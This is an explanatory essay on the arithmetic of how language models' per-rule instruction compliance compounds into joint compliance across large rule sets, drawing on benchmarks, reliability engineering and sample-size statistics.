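# Can per-rule compliance rise enough to make large instruction sets reliable?

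## Rules, rule sets and how compliance is measured

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer written requests, and many can also take actions such as changing a booking, editing a file or sending an email. Organisations that deploy them usually add standing rules on tone, format, permitted actions and forbidden topics, and expect the model to follow all of them in every conversation. People disagree about how reliably a model can follow dozens or hundreds of rules, partly because they count different things.

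An airline that runs its customer-service chat on a language model might give the model 100 rules. Some would resemble those in a test policy that *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces. The model must list the details of any booking change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. It may make only one tool call (a request to run an outside program, such as a booking lookup) at a time. It should transfer a customer to a human only when it cannot handle the request. Suppose the airline tests the model and finds that it follows each rule 99 times in 100. A conversation in which all the rules apply still gives the model 100 chances to break one, and the airline wants conversations with no broken rules. Can per-rule compliance rise enough to make such conversations the norm?

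### System prompts, policy files and instruction files

A system prompt is text that the model receives before the user's first message. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, describe it as the layer that fixes the assistant's identity, tools, output format and refusal behaviour. They gathered 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 vendors. Their admittedly rough classifier assigned about 58 percent of the words to tools and protocols and about 5 percent to safety policy.

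A policy file sets out an organisation's rules, for instance on refunds. Some developers paste the whole file into the system prompt. The τ-bench test, in which a model serves simulated airline and retail customers, does this (*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, 2025). Others leave the file where the model can open it. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) built 65 office tasks around company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, which the model had to find among the other files in its workspace and read.

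Coding agents, which are models equipped to edit and run software, can also get rules from an instruction file in the project folder, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular software projects and found such a file in 26.3 percent of them, with a median length of 818 words. These files add to the instructions the agent's vendor has already written. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, intercepted the first request that the agent Claude Code sent to its model and found that the user's sentence made up 0.03 percent of it. Their test sentence was only five words long, so the share would be higher in ordinary work, but most of what the model reads at the start still comes from someone other than the user.

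A model may read any of these rules and still break it, so compliance has to be measured as a rate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes CLAUDE.md files in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration".

Rule sets also tend to grow, often one incident at a time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 on, began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contained a rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Such a rule takes almost no effort to add. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* describes the result in shared projects, where every team adds its own instructions and nobody deletes any.

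Instructions are hard to delete, and *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) offers an explanation. Chakrabarti traced 247,694 individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file ended with 39. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to remove it. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget which failure a rule was meant to prevent, so any deletion risks bringing that failure back. Removing rules one at a time to test them doesn't reliably show which are unnecessary, because two rules may guard against the same failure, which then returns only when both are gone. To be certain, a maintainer would have to test every combination of rules, and the number of combinations doubles with each added rule.

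Because the project histories alone cannot prove that forgetting is the cause, Chakrabarti ran an experiment in which models maintained a prompt over 51 rounds. Prompts with notes recording why each rule existed ended 1.4 percent above the reference size, compared with 211 percent for prompts without notes. Zarzycki found that 74 percent of directives in real files give no reason.

### Per-rule and joint compliance

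A *rule* is one requirement placed on a model's output or actions, also called an "instruction" or "constraint" in research papers. A *rule set* is all the rules in force at once. Counting rules takes judgement because a single sentence of policy can contain several. *PolicyGuide* (2026), for example, breaks a 167-line airline policy into 43 rules and a retail policy into 28. Following the rules is also different from doing the task well. A model can write an accurate summary that ignores the word limit, or one that meets the limit but gets the facts wrong (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, 2026).

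*Per-rule compliance*, written p, is the share of individual rule checks that a model passes. The *error rate*, q, is 1 − p. *Joint compliance*, P, is the share of responses in which the model follows every applicable rule. Suppose a tester has m responses, each under n rules, and writes s = 1 when a response follows a rule and s = 0 when it does not. Then:

- p = (sum of all the s values) ÷ (m × n)
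- P = (number of responses whose s values are all 1) ÷ m

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, call the two measures instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.

A small case makes the difference visible. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for developers, includes a sample prompt for a fictional car insurer, Acme, with five numbered guardrails. Slightly shortened, they are:

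1. Give information only about the insurance types Acme offers.
2. If a customer asks about another type, say politely that Acme does not provide it.
3. Do not speculate about future products.
4. Do not make promises or agreements without authority.
5. Do not mention competitors' products.

Suppose four customers ask about home, boat, travel and pet insurance, none of which Acme sells. The model politely turns all four down. It also tells the boat owner that Acme will probably sell boat insurance next year, and it recommends a rival firm to the traveller.

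| Response | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | All followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Travel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The model passes 18 of 20 checks, so per-rule compliance is 90 percent. Two of the four responses pass every check, so joint compliance is 50 percent.

A second model answers the same customers. It follows every rule in its first three responses but breaks four in the last, where it describes a pet policy as if Acme sold one (rules 1 and 2), promises cover from that evening (rule 4) and calls the policy cheaper than a named rival's (rule 5). It passes 16 of 20 checks, or 80 percent, and three of its four responses, or 75 percent, break no rules. The second model therefore has lower per-rule compliance than the first but clearly higher joint compliance.

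The reversal happens because joint compliance depends on how violations are distributed across responses as well as on how many there are. For a given number of violations, joint compliance is lowest when each falls in a different response and highest when they are concentrated in as few responses as possible. For n rules, each with error rate q, it can range from 1 − nq (or zero, if that is negative) to 1 − q. For the airline, with 100 rules and 99 percent per-rule compliance, the range is 0 to 99 percent. A set of 100 responses would contain 100 violations, leaving no fully compliant responses if each had one violation and 99 if a single response had them all. If violations are independent, the per-rule compliance rates multiply, and joint compliance falls exponentially as rules are added.

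Such reversals also occur in real tests. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, ranked 15 models by both measures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came third by joint compliance but eleventh by per-rule compliance. Formatting probably contributed. The model often left out the tags marking its final answer, so the scoring program read the whole output, which can make a response fail several rules at once.

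Testers can also inflate per-rule compliance without meaning to. Most rules in a large set are conditional, so when a customer asks about baggage, the model has no chance to break the rule on refunds. A *live rule* is one whose condition is met in the current conversation. If 10 of the airline's 100 rules are live and the model breaks one of them, per-rule compliance is 99 percent when the tester counts the 90 idle rules as followed, but 90 percent when the tester counts only live rules. The conversation fails on joint compliance under either method.

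Which measure to use depends on how much harm a single violation does. Anthropic's support guide sets a separate target for each criterion: 95 percent of responses should stay on topic, and relevant links should appear in 80 percent of the interactions where they would help, but decisions about when to offer a quote, and the quotes themselves, should be 100 percent accurate. Separate figures make sense there because a missing link does little harm and a developer needs to know which behaviour to fix. When one breach ruins the outcome, joint compliance is the figure that matters. Panavas and colleagues argue that a workflow fails if even one control is violated, however much of the rest went well. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, makes a similar point in Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, saying that "90% consistency is not okay" in financial services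 or healthcare.

Neither measure weights violations by severity, so an unauthorised promise counts the same as a stray mention of a competitor. An organisation that cares about the difference can compute joint compliance over its critical rules alone and track the others separately.

### Checkers and strict grading

A *checker* is a program or model that tests whether an output breaks a rule. Program checkers go back to IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, at a time when evaluation relied on slow human raters or on other models' judgments. IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three rules drawn from 25 kinds that a short program can verify, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Later benchmarks used the same method with more rules.

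Even simple checking programs make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a rule to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has obeyed, but a program comparing the text character by character finds extra asterisks and records a failure. They therefore added a looser score, for which the program also checks versions of the response with such formatting, the first line or the last line removed. This score can wrongly pass a response that breaks a rule, such as one that is over its word limit until a line is removed.

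Programs can check actions as well as text. In one of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, the model must schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already holds 283 events. The program checks that the interviews are at the right times and that the calendar ends with exactly 286 events, so a model that adds or deletes any other event fails.

A simple program such as a word counter can't check whether a reply was polite or speculated about future products. For rules like these, testers use a model judge, a second language model that reads the response and the rule and decides whether the response complies. Judges can check far more of what real policies contain, but they are less accurate. Harada and colleagues scored responses under five rules with both methods. The program found 57 percent of the responses fully compliant, while the judge, GPT-4o, passed 82 percent. The judge became more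 lenient as the number of rules grew. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer judges may do better, but long rule sets magnify even small judging errors, whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1 percent of the checks that a model passed, a flawless response under 100 rules will receive one false alarm on average, and measured joint compliance will look very poor.

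Some tests combine the two kinds of checker. *CXBench* (2026), which covers customer service in regulated industries, uses programs to check hard rules and a model judge with a checklist to check the rest, and a case passes only if both parts pass. This is *strict grading*, in which a response or a whole task counts as a success only when it passes every check. τ-bench similarly gives zero to a model that fulfils the customer's request but breaks one line of policy. (Zhou and colleagues use "strict" to mean checking the text without first stripping its formatting.) Strict grading over a rule set measures joint compliance, and it is the standard that the airline's 100 rules would have to meet.

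### Three views on large rule sets

Researchers and builders disagree about whether large rule sets can become reliable. Some, drawing on measurements like Vasileva's, expect small per-rule shortfalls to keep compounding, so that models often break at least one rule. Others expect error rates to fall faster across model generations than rule sets grow, making joint compliance high even for long lists. Salesforce and many other builders hold that a single pass (one response, without outside checking, retries or repair) is not enough, and that reliability has to come from checkers, repair, fixed program steps or shorter rule sets.

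## What raising per-rule compliance from 95 to 99 percent does to joint compliance

If the airline's model improves from following each of its 100 rules 95 percent of the time to 99 percent, the share of responses with no violation rises from 0.6 percent to 36.6 percent. Most responses still break at least one rule. At 99.9 percent per rule, the share with no violation reaches 90.5 percent. Each share is the per-rule rate raised to the 100th power, which assumes that violations are independent.

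### The product rule

Let a model follow each rule with probability p. It follows the first rule in a share p of its responses. Violations are independent if breaking one rule makes breaking another neither more nor less likely. In that case the model also follows the second rule in a share p of those responses, so it follows both in p × p of the total. At 95 percent per rule, that is 90.25 percent. Every further rule multiplies the result by p again, and for n rules:

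P = p^n

This is the *product rule*. When rules have different rates, the same reasoning gives P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

The short form is exact only if every rule has the same p, violations are independent and every rule applies. If only 10 of the airline's 100 rules apply in a conversation, n is 10 and p is the compliance rate for rules that apply. Violations can also cluster. Compliance with one rule often falls when others are added, so p should be measured with the whole rule set in place. For sets of ten rules, Harada and colleagues predicted joint compliance to within 2 percentage points on average by multiplying rates measured with all ten rules present. When they used rates measured one rule at a time, their predictions were off by 34 points.

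Unequal rates lower joint compliance, because for a given average the product is highest when all the rates are the same. If 98 of the airline's rules never fail and the other two each fail half the time, average compliance is still 99 percent, but joint compliance is 25 percent instead of 36.6. A single rule that the model always breaks brings joint compliance to zero. A tester should therefore check each rule's rate before applying the formula, since two rules may need rewriting even when the average is 99 percent.

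There is also an approximation that makes the arithmetic easier to do in one's head. Since p = 1 − q, the product rule is P = (1 − q)^n. Taking natural logarithms gives ln P = n × ln(1 − q), and for small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q. So:

P ≈ e^(−nq)

where e is about 2.718. The product nq is the average number of violations per response, and joint compliance depends on almost nothing else. An average of one violation per response means that about 37 percent of responses are clean, whether the model has 100 rules at 99 percent or 1,000 at 99.9. An average of 0.1 means about 90 percent, and an average of 5 means less than 1 percent. For 100 rules at 99 percent the approximation gives 36.8 percent, against an exact 36.6. It is cruder at 95 percent, where it gives 0.67 instead of 0.59, though nobody would deploy the model on either figure.

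When nq is well below one, the expression simplifies again, to P ≈ 1 − nq. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to estimate how often a model gets a whole answer wrong, which is roughly the error on each token (the word fragments in which models write) times the number of tokens. For rule sets, 1 − nq is also the lower limit on joint compliance when violations are not independent. With 100 rules at 99 percent that limit is zero, so joint compliance depends heavily on whether violations are independent. At 99.99 percent per rule, the product rule gives 99.0 percent and the possible range is 99.0 to 99.99 percent, so the model follows a 100-rule set reliably however its violations are distributed.

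### Joint compliance for rule sets of 10 to 500 rules

The table applies the product rule to five levels of per-rule compliance. Each entry is the percentage of responses with no violation.

| Per-rule compliance | 10 rules | 20 rules | 50 rules | 100 rules | 500 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9 | 35.8 | 7.7 | 0.6 | under 0.1 |
| 97% | 73.7 | 54.4 | 21.8 | 4.8 | under 0.1 |
| 99% | 90.4 | 81.8 | 60.5 | 36.6 | 0.7 |
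| 99.9% | 99.0 | 98.0 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 60.6 |
| 99.99% | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.1 |

The effect of raising per-rule compliance from 95 to 99 percent depends on the number of rules. With 10 rules, joint compliance rises by roughly 30 percentage points. The gain is largest at about 40 rules, where joint compliance goes from 13 to 67 percent, and it shrinks beyond that. At 500 rules, the share of responses that follow every rule rises from about one in 140 billion to about one in 150, which is still too low to be useful. For a set that long, improvements become useful only when per-rule compliance is somewhere above 99.8 percent.

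Some recent measurements resemble the top row of the table, where joint compliance is close to zero by 100 rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on sets of 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as word-count ranges, forbidden words and exact opening text. At 80 rules, none of the models produced a perfect response in its 160 attempts, which were spread over four ways of formatting the rules and two places to put them. Under the product rule, a model with 99 percent per-rule compliance would have produced about 72 perfect responses, and a model with 95 percent would have produced two or three. Either per-rule compliance at that length was around 95 percent or lower, or a few rules failed almost every time. The count of perfect responses can't distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason to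 publish the compliance rate for each rule as well.

Engineers worked out the same arithmetic for missiles. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, recount that Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all failed despite high-quality parts, and that the mathematician Robert Lusser then derived the product law for systems that work only if every component works. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 such components, each 99 percent reliable, would succeed 60 percent of the time, and one with 300 components only 5 percent of the time. Keeping failures to 5 percent with 50 components would require each to be 99.9 percent reliable. Reliability engineers call this a series system. *Assessing Product Reliability*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives two conditions for it: components fail independently, and the first failure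 fails the whole system. A rule set has to meet the same conditions under strict grading. Manufacturers multiply the yields of the steps in a process to get rolled throughput yield, the chance that a unit passes every step without a defect or rework. A line of 100 steps, each with a 99 percent yield, produces about 37 such units in every 100.

### How many rules a given accuracy can support

An organisation often starts from the other end. It knows how reliable its responses must be and wants to know how many rules the model can carry. Taking logarithms of P = p^n and solving for n gives:

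n = ln P ÷ ln p

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression for long tasks, with steps in place of rules. They assume that accuracy is constant across steps and that the model never corrects a mistake. They treat the result as a guide to intuition because the models they tested became less accurate as a task went on.

The *50 percent rule count* is the number of rules at which half of all responses contain a violation. Setting P to one half gives a count of about 0.69 ÷ q. The next table lists this count and the counts for stricter targets, rounded down to whole rules except in the first column.

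| Per-rule compliance | Rules at 50% joint compliance | Rules at 90% | Rules at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 97% | 22.8 | 3 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

In each column, the allowable number of rules is inversely proportional to the per-rule error rate. Going from 95 to 99 percent compliance cuts errors to a fifth and raises the number of rules at which joint compliance is 50 percent from 13.5 to 69, or about five times. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts errors to a tenth and allows ten times as many rules, although per-rule compliance rises by less than one percentage point.

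Reading across each row shows that a stricter target allows far fewer rules. A team that wants nine clean responses in ten, instead of one in two, can use less than a sixth as many rules. Moving from 90 to 99 percent reduces the number by another factor of about ten. At 95 percent per rule, a model cannot meet the 99 percent target with even one rule, because it breaks that rule one time in twenty.

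Whether such improvements look large or small depends on how the organisation uses them. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants higher accuracy within each interval, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants the agent to finish longer tasks within a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. The same distinction applies to rule sets. An airline with a fixed list of 20 rules gains less than two percentage points of joint compliance when its model goes from 99.9 to 99.99 percent per-rule compliance. With the same improvement, an airline whose list keeps growing can have ten times as many rules with joint compliance no worse than before.

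Sinha and colleagues make a related calculation for the length of task that a model completes half the time. Each doubling of that length requires a smaller gain in per-step accuracy than the last. Similarly, for a model to follow every rule half the time, per-rule compliance must be 95.8 percent with 16 rules, 97.9 percent with 32, 98.9 percent with 64 and 99.5 percent with 128. On a chart of per-rule compliance, these gains would look like a plateau, even though each step halves the error rate. The formula can't be used to predict how hard the next halving will be.

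Published rule counts are comparable only when they use the same threshold. Vasileva reports the "compositional half-life", the smallest number of rules at which joint compliance drops below half, which is equivalent to the 50 percent rule count. It was 7 for GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, which under the product rule corresponds to per-rule compliance of about 90 percent on a demanding set of rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, instead sets the threshold on the share of individual checks passed. The model has to replace words in a meaningless text, and each rule gives one word and its replacement. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could be given 37 or 38 such rules and still make 95 percent of the replacements correctly. If 37 rules each applied once at 95 percent, the model would follow all of them in only 15 percent of responses, well below Vasileva's 50 percent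 threshold. The tasks also differ, so neither count converts neatly into the other.

To find the accuracy that a given rule set requires, solve the product rule for p:

p = P^(1/n)

For a model to reach 90 percent joint compliance on 100 rules, its per-rule compliance must be 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.895 percent. This means it can break a rule only about once in 950 checks. A model at 99 percent breaks a rule once in 100 checks, so it would have to make about 9.5 times fewer errors. With 500 rules, per-rule compliance must be 99.979 percent, or one violation in about 4,700 checks.

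When error rates differ between rules, the approximation becomes P ≈ e^(−(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)), so joint compliance depends on the sum of the error rates. For 90 percent joint compliance, that sum can be at most about 10.5 percent. One rule that fails 5 percent of the time accounts for nearly half of it, and the other 99 rules would then each have to reach about 99.945 percent compliance. Improving or dropping that one rule would be easier than raising compliance on all the others.

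### From one response to 1,000 a day

At 99 percent per-rule compliance, with all 100 rules in effect, the airline's model commits an average of one violation per response. If violations are independent, 36.6 percent of responses contain none, 37.0 percent contain exactly one, 18.5 percent contain two and 7.9 percent contain three or more. Someone who reads only a few conversations could see no violations and conclude that the model is dependable.

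At 1,000 responses a day the model faces 100,000 rule checks, and the averages become hard to miss.

| Per-rule compliance | Expected violations a day | Responses with at least one | Clean responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 994 | 6 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 634 | 366 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 95 | 905 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 10 | 990 |

Raising per-rule compliance from 95 to 99 percent removes four in five violations but only about a third of faulty responses, meaning those with at least one violation. Much of the improvement only reduces the average number of violations in a faulty response, from five to 1.6. At 99 percent and above, most faulty responses have only one or two violations, so further gains in accuracy make more of them fully compliant. A company that pays staff to correct each violation would therefore cut that cost by 80 percent by going from 95 to 99 percent, while a company that has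 to discard every faulty response would benefit much less until compliance rose above 99 percent.

The expected number of violations in the table is the same whether or not violations are independent, because averages add up either way. The other two columns do depend on independence. If violations tend to occur together, the same 1,000 violations will fall in fewer than 634 responses.

Even at 99.99 percent accuracy, the airline would have to deal with ten violations a day, or 3,650 a year. To have a 90 percent chance of getting through a day without any, the model could break a rule no more than about once in a million checks.

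### How many checks a claim of high compliance needs

Small tests cannot establish compliance rates this high. A model that breaks rules 1 percent of the time would still get through 100 checks without a violation 36.6 percent of the time (0.99^100), so a clean result does little to rule out a 1 percent violation rate.

The product rule also gives the number of checks that would. If the true error rate is q, the chance of seeing no violation in N independent checks is (1 − q)^N. For 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below q, the tester needs N large enough to bring this chance down to 5 percent:

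N = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 3 ÷ q

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 checks without a violation. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000, and below 0.01 percent about 30,000. These figures follow from what statisticians call the rule of three, which divides three by the number of checks to get the upper limit on the error rate. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to the number of patients when a side effect has not appeared in any trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the absence of cases does not prove that the drug is free of the effect. Testers can also choose a different confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for small early trials. At 99 percent confidence, showing that the error rate is below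 0.1 percent takes about 4,600 checks without a violation.

A model needs a true error rate well below the bound to have a good chance of passing. At a rate of exactly 0.1 percent, it has only a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 checks without a violation. At 0.01 percent, it still has about a one-in-four chance of at least one violation. The tester can allow for a single violation by planning a longer test, of about 4,700 checks, but has to decide this beforehand. Running more checks only after a failure, and stopping once the total looks good, would make the stated confidence too high.

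The airline may need more than 30 responses to get the precision of 3,000 independent checks, even though each response involves 100 rules, because checks on the same response may not be independent. Kutomanov cites an analysis by Miller which found that when test questions are related, for instance because several concern one text, the true standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) can be three times the one calculated as if they were independent. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of checks, 3,000 checks with that large an error would be only as precise as about 330 independent ones.

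Testing joint compliance directly avoids part of the problem. If 29 responses in a row contain no violation, the airline can be 95 percent confident that joint compliance is above 90 percent. The calculation assumes only that the responses are independent of one another, so it holds however violations cluster within a response. The 29 conversations must resemble those real customers will start, and all 100 rules must be active for the result to cover the full set.

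Neither test establishes much about any particular rule. Thirty responses without a violation contain 3,000 checks in total but only 30 of each rule, and 30 clean checks are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. If the rule against unauthorised promises matters more than the others, the airline has to test that rule 3,000 times without a violation to show that the model breaks it less than once in 1,000. Showing the same for every rule would take 3,000 responses with all the rules active and no violations in 300,000 checks.

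## The case that compounding will keep large rule sets unreliable

Pessimists about large rule sets doubt that a model working in a single pass can reach the error rates these sets demand and stay there as the list of rules grows. Their argument has four premises:

1. Per-rule compliance stays below 100 percent.
2. A response succeeds only if it follows every rule.
3. Violations are close to independent, so the per-rule rates multiply.
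4. Organisations add rules as models improve.

The argument fails if the number of rules stops growing, since a model that reached 99.99 percent per-rule compliance would follow a 100-rule set reliably. Joint compliance stays low only if the list grows about as fast as the per-rule error rate falls.

Not every organisation needs each response to follow every rule. Most of the experimental evidence concerns two other claims, that failures compound across rules and that models' per-rule compliance is well below the level needed for reliability.

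### A stress test with up to 20 guardrails

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, made an early measurement. They added between 1 and 20 guardrails to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Each one required the model to output certain text under a certain condition. The researchers then sent one message to trigger each guardrail, in random order, and counted a conversation as a success only if the model responded correctly to every message. They ran 100 conversations for each number of guardrails.

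The five models followed a few guardrails reasonably well, but their success rates fell towards zero as the number of guardrails rose. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, did better than GPT-4o, which does not. The prompts contained no conflicting instructions and no tools, so little besides the rules made the task difficult. Real prompts the team collected averaged 5.1 guardrails.

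Mu and colleagues suggested that too many guardrails overwhelm a model's "working memory". The share of perfect conversations can't confirm this, because a model that breaks each rule at a low, constant rate would also have almost no perfect conversations when there are many rules. Conversations with 20 guardrails were also longer, since each guardrail needed its own trigger message. To separate compounding from overload, a tester has to record the result for every rule and vary the number of rules while holding other things fixed. The test is now mainly of historical interest, since all five models are old.

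### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva did this on a large scale in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, whose full version dates from August 2026. Each prompt asks for a short text that follows 1 to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Vasileva checked every rule with a program instead of a model judge, because a judge may lose track of a long list of rules just as the model writing the text does.

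To help isolate the effect of the number of rules, Vasileva keeps settings such as the word-count range the same whether a prompt has one rule or twelve, and randomizes the order of the rules. A filter discards combinations of rules that contradict each other, which is about 98 percent of combinations at 12 rules. The evaluation covers 15 models from eight families and 369,753 rule checks. Of these, 55,645 come from prompts that Vasileva deliberately made impossible. No model passed every rule on any of those prompts, which is some evidence that the checkers catch violations. The results below come from the other 314,108 checks.

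Averaged over the 15 models, per-rule compliance with k rules in the prompt closely follows a simple formula:

per-rule compliance = 72.0 percent × 0.922^(k−1)

A model given one rule follows it about 72 percent of the time, and each added rule multiplies that rate by 0.922. That gives a per-rule rate of 41 percent with 8 rules and 29 percent with 12. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with 1 to 8 rules, and it predicted the results for 9 to 12 rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of responses that follow every rule falls much faster, to 5.7 percent with 8 rules and 1.4 percent with 12.

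The averages cover very different models. The table gives per-rule compliance at three list lengths for eight of them, along with the 50 percent rule count.

| Model | 1 rule | 6 rules | 12 rules | 50 percent rule count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 85.8 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 78.0 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 45.9 | 17.9 | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3 | 65.0 | 23.5 | 3 |
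| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6 | 40.1 | 14.4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4 | 36.1 | 15.3 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 47.3 | 37.3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models drop below half at three rules or fewer. Vasileva's summary, that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six rules, therefore describes only the best two models.

Compounding alone does not explain the collapse in GPT-5.5's row. If the model had kept its single-rule rate of 98.4 percent, the product rule would give 82 percent joint compliance with 12 rules. Instead, its per-rule rate fell to 53 percent. This is a *load effect*, a fall in compliance with a given rule when other rules are added. Much of the support for the pessimistic case comes from the load effect, which the four premises don't mention.

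Longer rule lists reduce compliance with some rules more than others. Compliance with rules about the structure of a text, such as an exact number of sentences, fell twice as fast as compliance with rules about particular letters and words. Models had the most trouble with rules they had to track throughout the response. Compliance fell fastest for rules with many near misses. For example, a 48-word text earns a partial score of 0.96 when the rule requires 50 words, but it still fails. On the rule that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 79 percent, but only 28 percent of responses passed. Compliance with a ban on one specific word stayed at about 90 percent across all list lengths.

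### How far failures go together

The claim that failures multiply rests on a separate measurement. For 601 pairs of rule types, Vasileva calculated the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 when failing one rule doesn't change the chance of failing the other, 1 when a model always fails both or neither, and negative when failing one makes failing the other less likely. She calculated it separately for each combination of model and number of rules, because weak models and long lists produce many failures of every kind, and pooling the results would make unrelated rules look connected.

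The average correlation between rules was 0.067, and 54 percent of pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The few strong correlations have a mechanical cause. For example, one rule requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a word, and another fixes the number of sentences. Their correlation is 0.50 because a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks both.

Vasileva infers that no choice of rules would ease the problem, but she seems to have looked for the wrong sign of correlation. She expected pairs of rules that are easier to follow together than separately to show up as negative correlations, and found only one below −0.05. Positive correlation raises joint compliance, because it concentrates violations in fewer responses. Even a weak positive correlation can matter over a long list. Suppose a model follows each of 12 rules 90 percent of the time. If failures are independent,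 joint compliance is 28 percent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, a standard statistical model for correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial) would give about 40 percent. That figure is only a rough guide because the real correlations are concentrated in a few clusters of rules, though joint compliance in the test was higher than the product of the pooled rates.

The correlation also depends on the task and on the version of the study. In an earlier version for the ICML conference, with 30 rule types and 14 models, Vasileva reported an average correlation of 0.017 and a performance floor of about 16 percent. In the full version, the average is higher and the pooled results no longer show a floor. The earlier version also included a test in which ten image-reading models selected items from generated scenes under several rules. Their failures had a correlation of 0.89 because a model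 that misread the scene tended to fail all the rules at once. The finding that failures are nearly independent therefore applies to written text under these rules, and the correlation needs to be measured separately for other tasks.

### Planning, self-correction and retries

Planning first should help a model if its failures come from disorganised writing. If the failures come from many separate small chances of error, planning should change little, but further attempts should help somewhat. Vasileva tested three interventions, each on three models.

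To test planning, she told Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to make a plan before writing, and compared this with a prompt of equal length that did not ask for a plan. With planning, per-rule compliance started at 90.2 percent and kept 95.2 percent of its value with each added rule. Without planning, the figures were 93.0 and 94.8 percent. Planning did not consistently raise or lower the 50 percent rule count. Two of the three models always followed the planning instructions, so the intervention is unlikely to have failed because models ignored it.

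In the self-correction test, the same three models had to check and revise their own responses. Joint compliance rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus. The weakest model gained the most, as one would expect if a second pass mainly fixes responses with small faults.

To test retries, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote five responses to the same prompt, which counted as passed if any of the five followed every rule. If attempts were independent, a model with joint compliance P would pass with probability 1 − (1 − P)^5. A model that passes a third of the time with one attempt would then pass 87 percent of the time with five, a gain of more than 50 points. The largest gains Vasileva observed were 22 to 24 points. The five responses were almost always different, but they tended to break the same rules.

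Within a response, breaking one rule barely affects whether the model breaks another, so the compliance rates multiply. But when the model answers the same prompt several times, it usually fails or succeeds consistently, so retries help less than the formula predicts. Self-correction and retries each raised the 50 percent rule count by only one or two rules.

Vasileva concludes, by ruling out the alternatives, that only higher per-rule compliance will make large rule sets reliable. With a fixed number of nearly independent rules, the chance of following all of them is close to the product of the individual compliance rates. Rearranging the rules does not help, since a rule's position in the prompt had almost no effect on whether models followed it. Planning does not help either, and extra attempts soon reach a limit.

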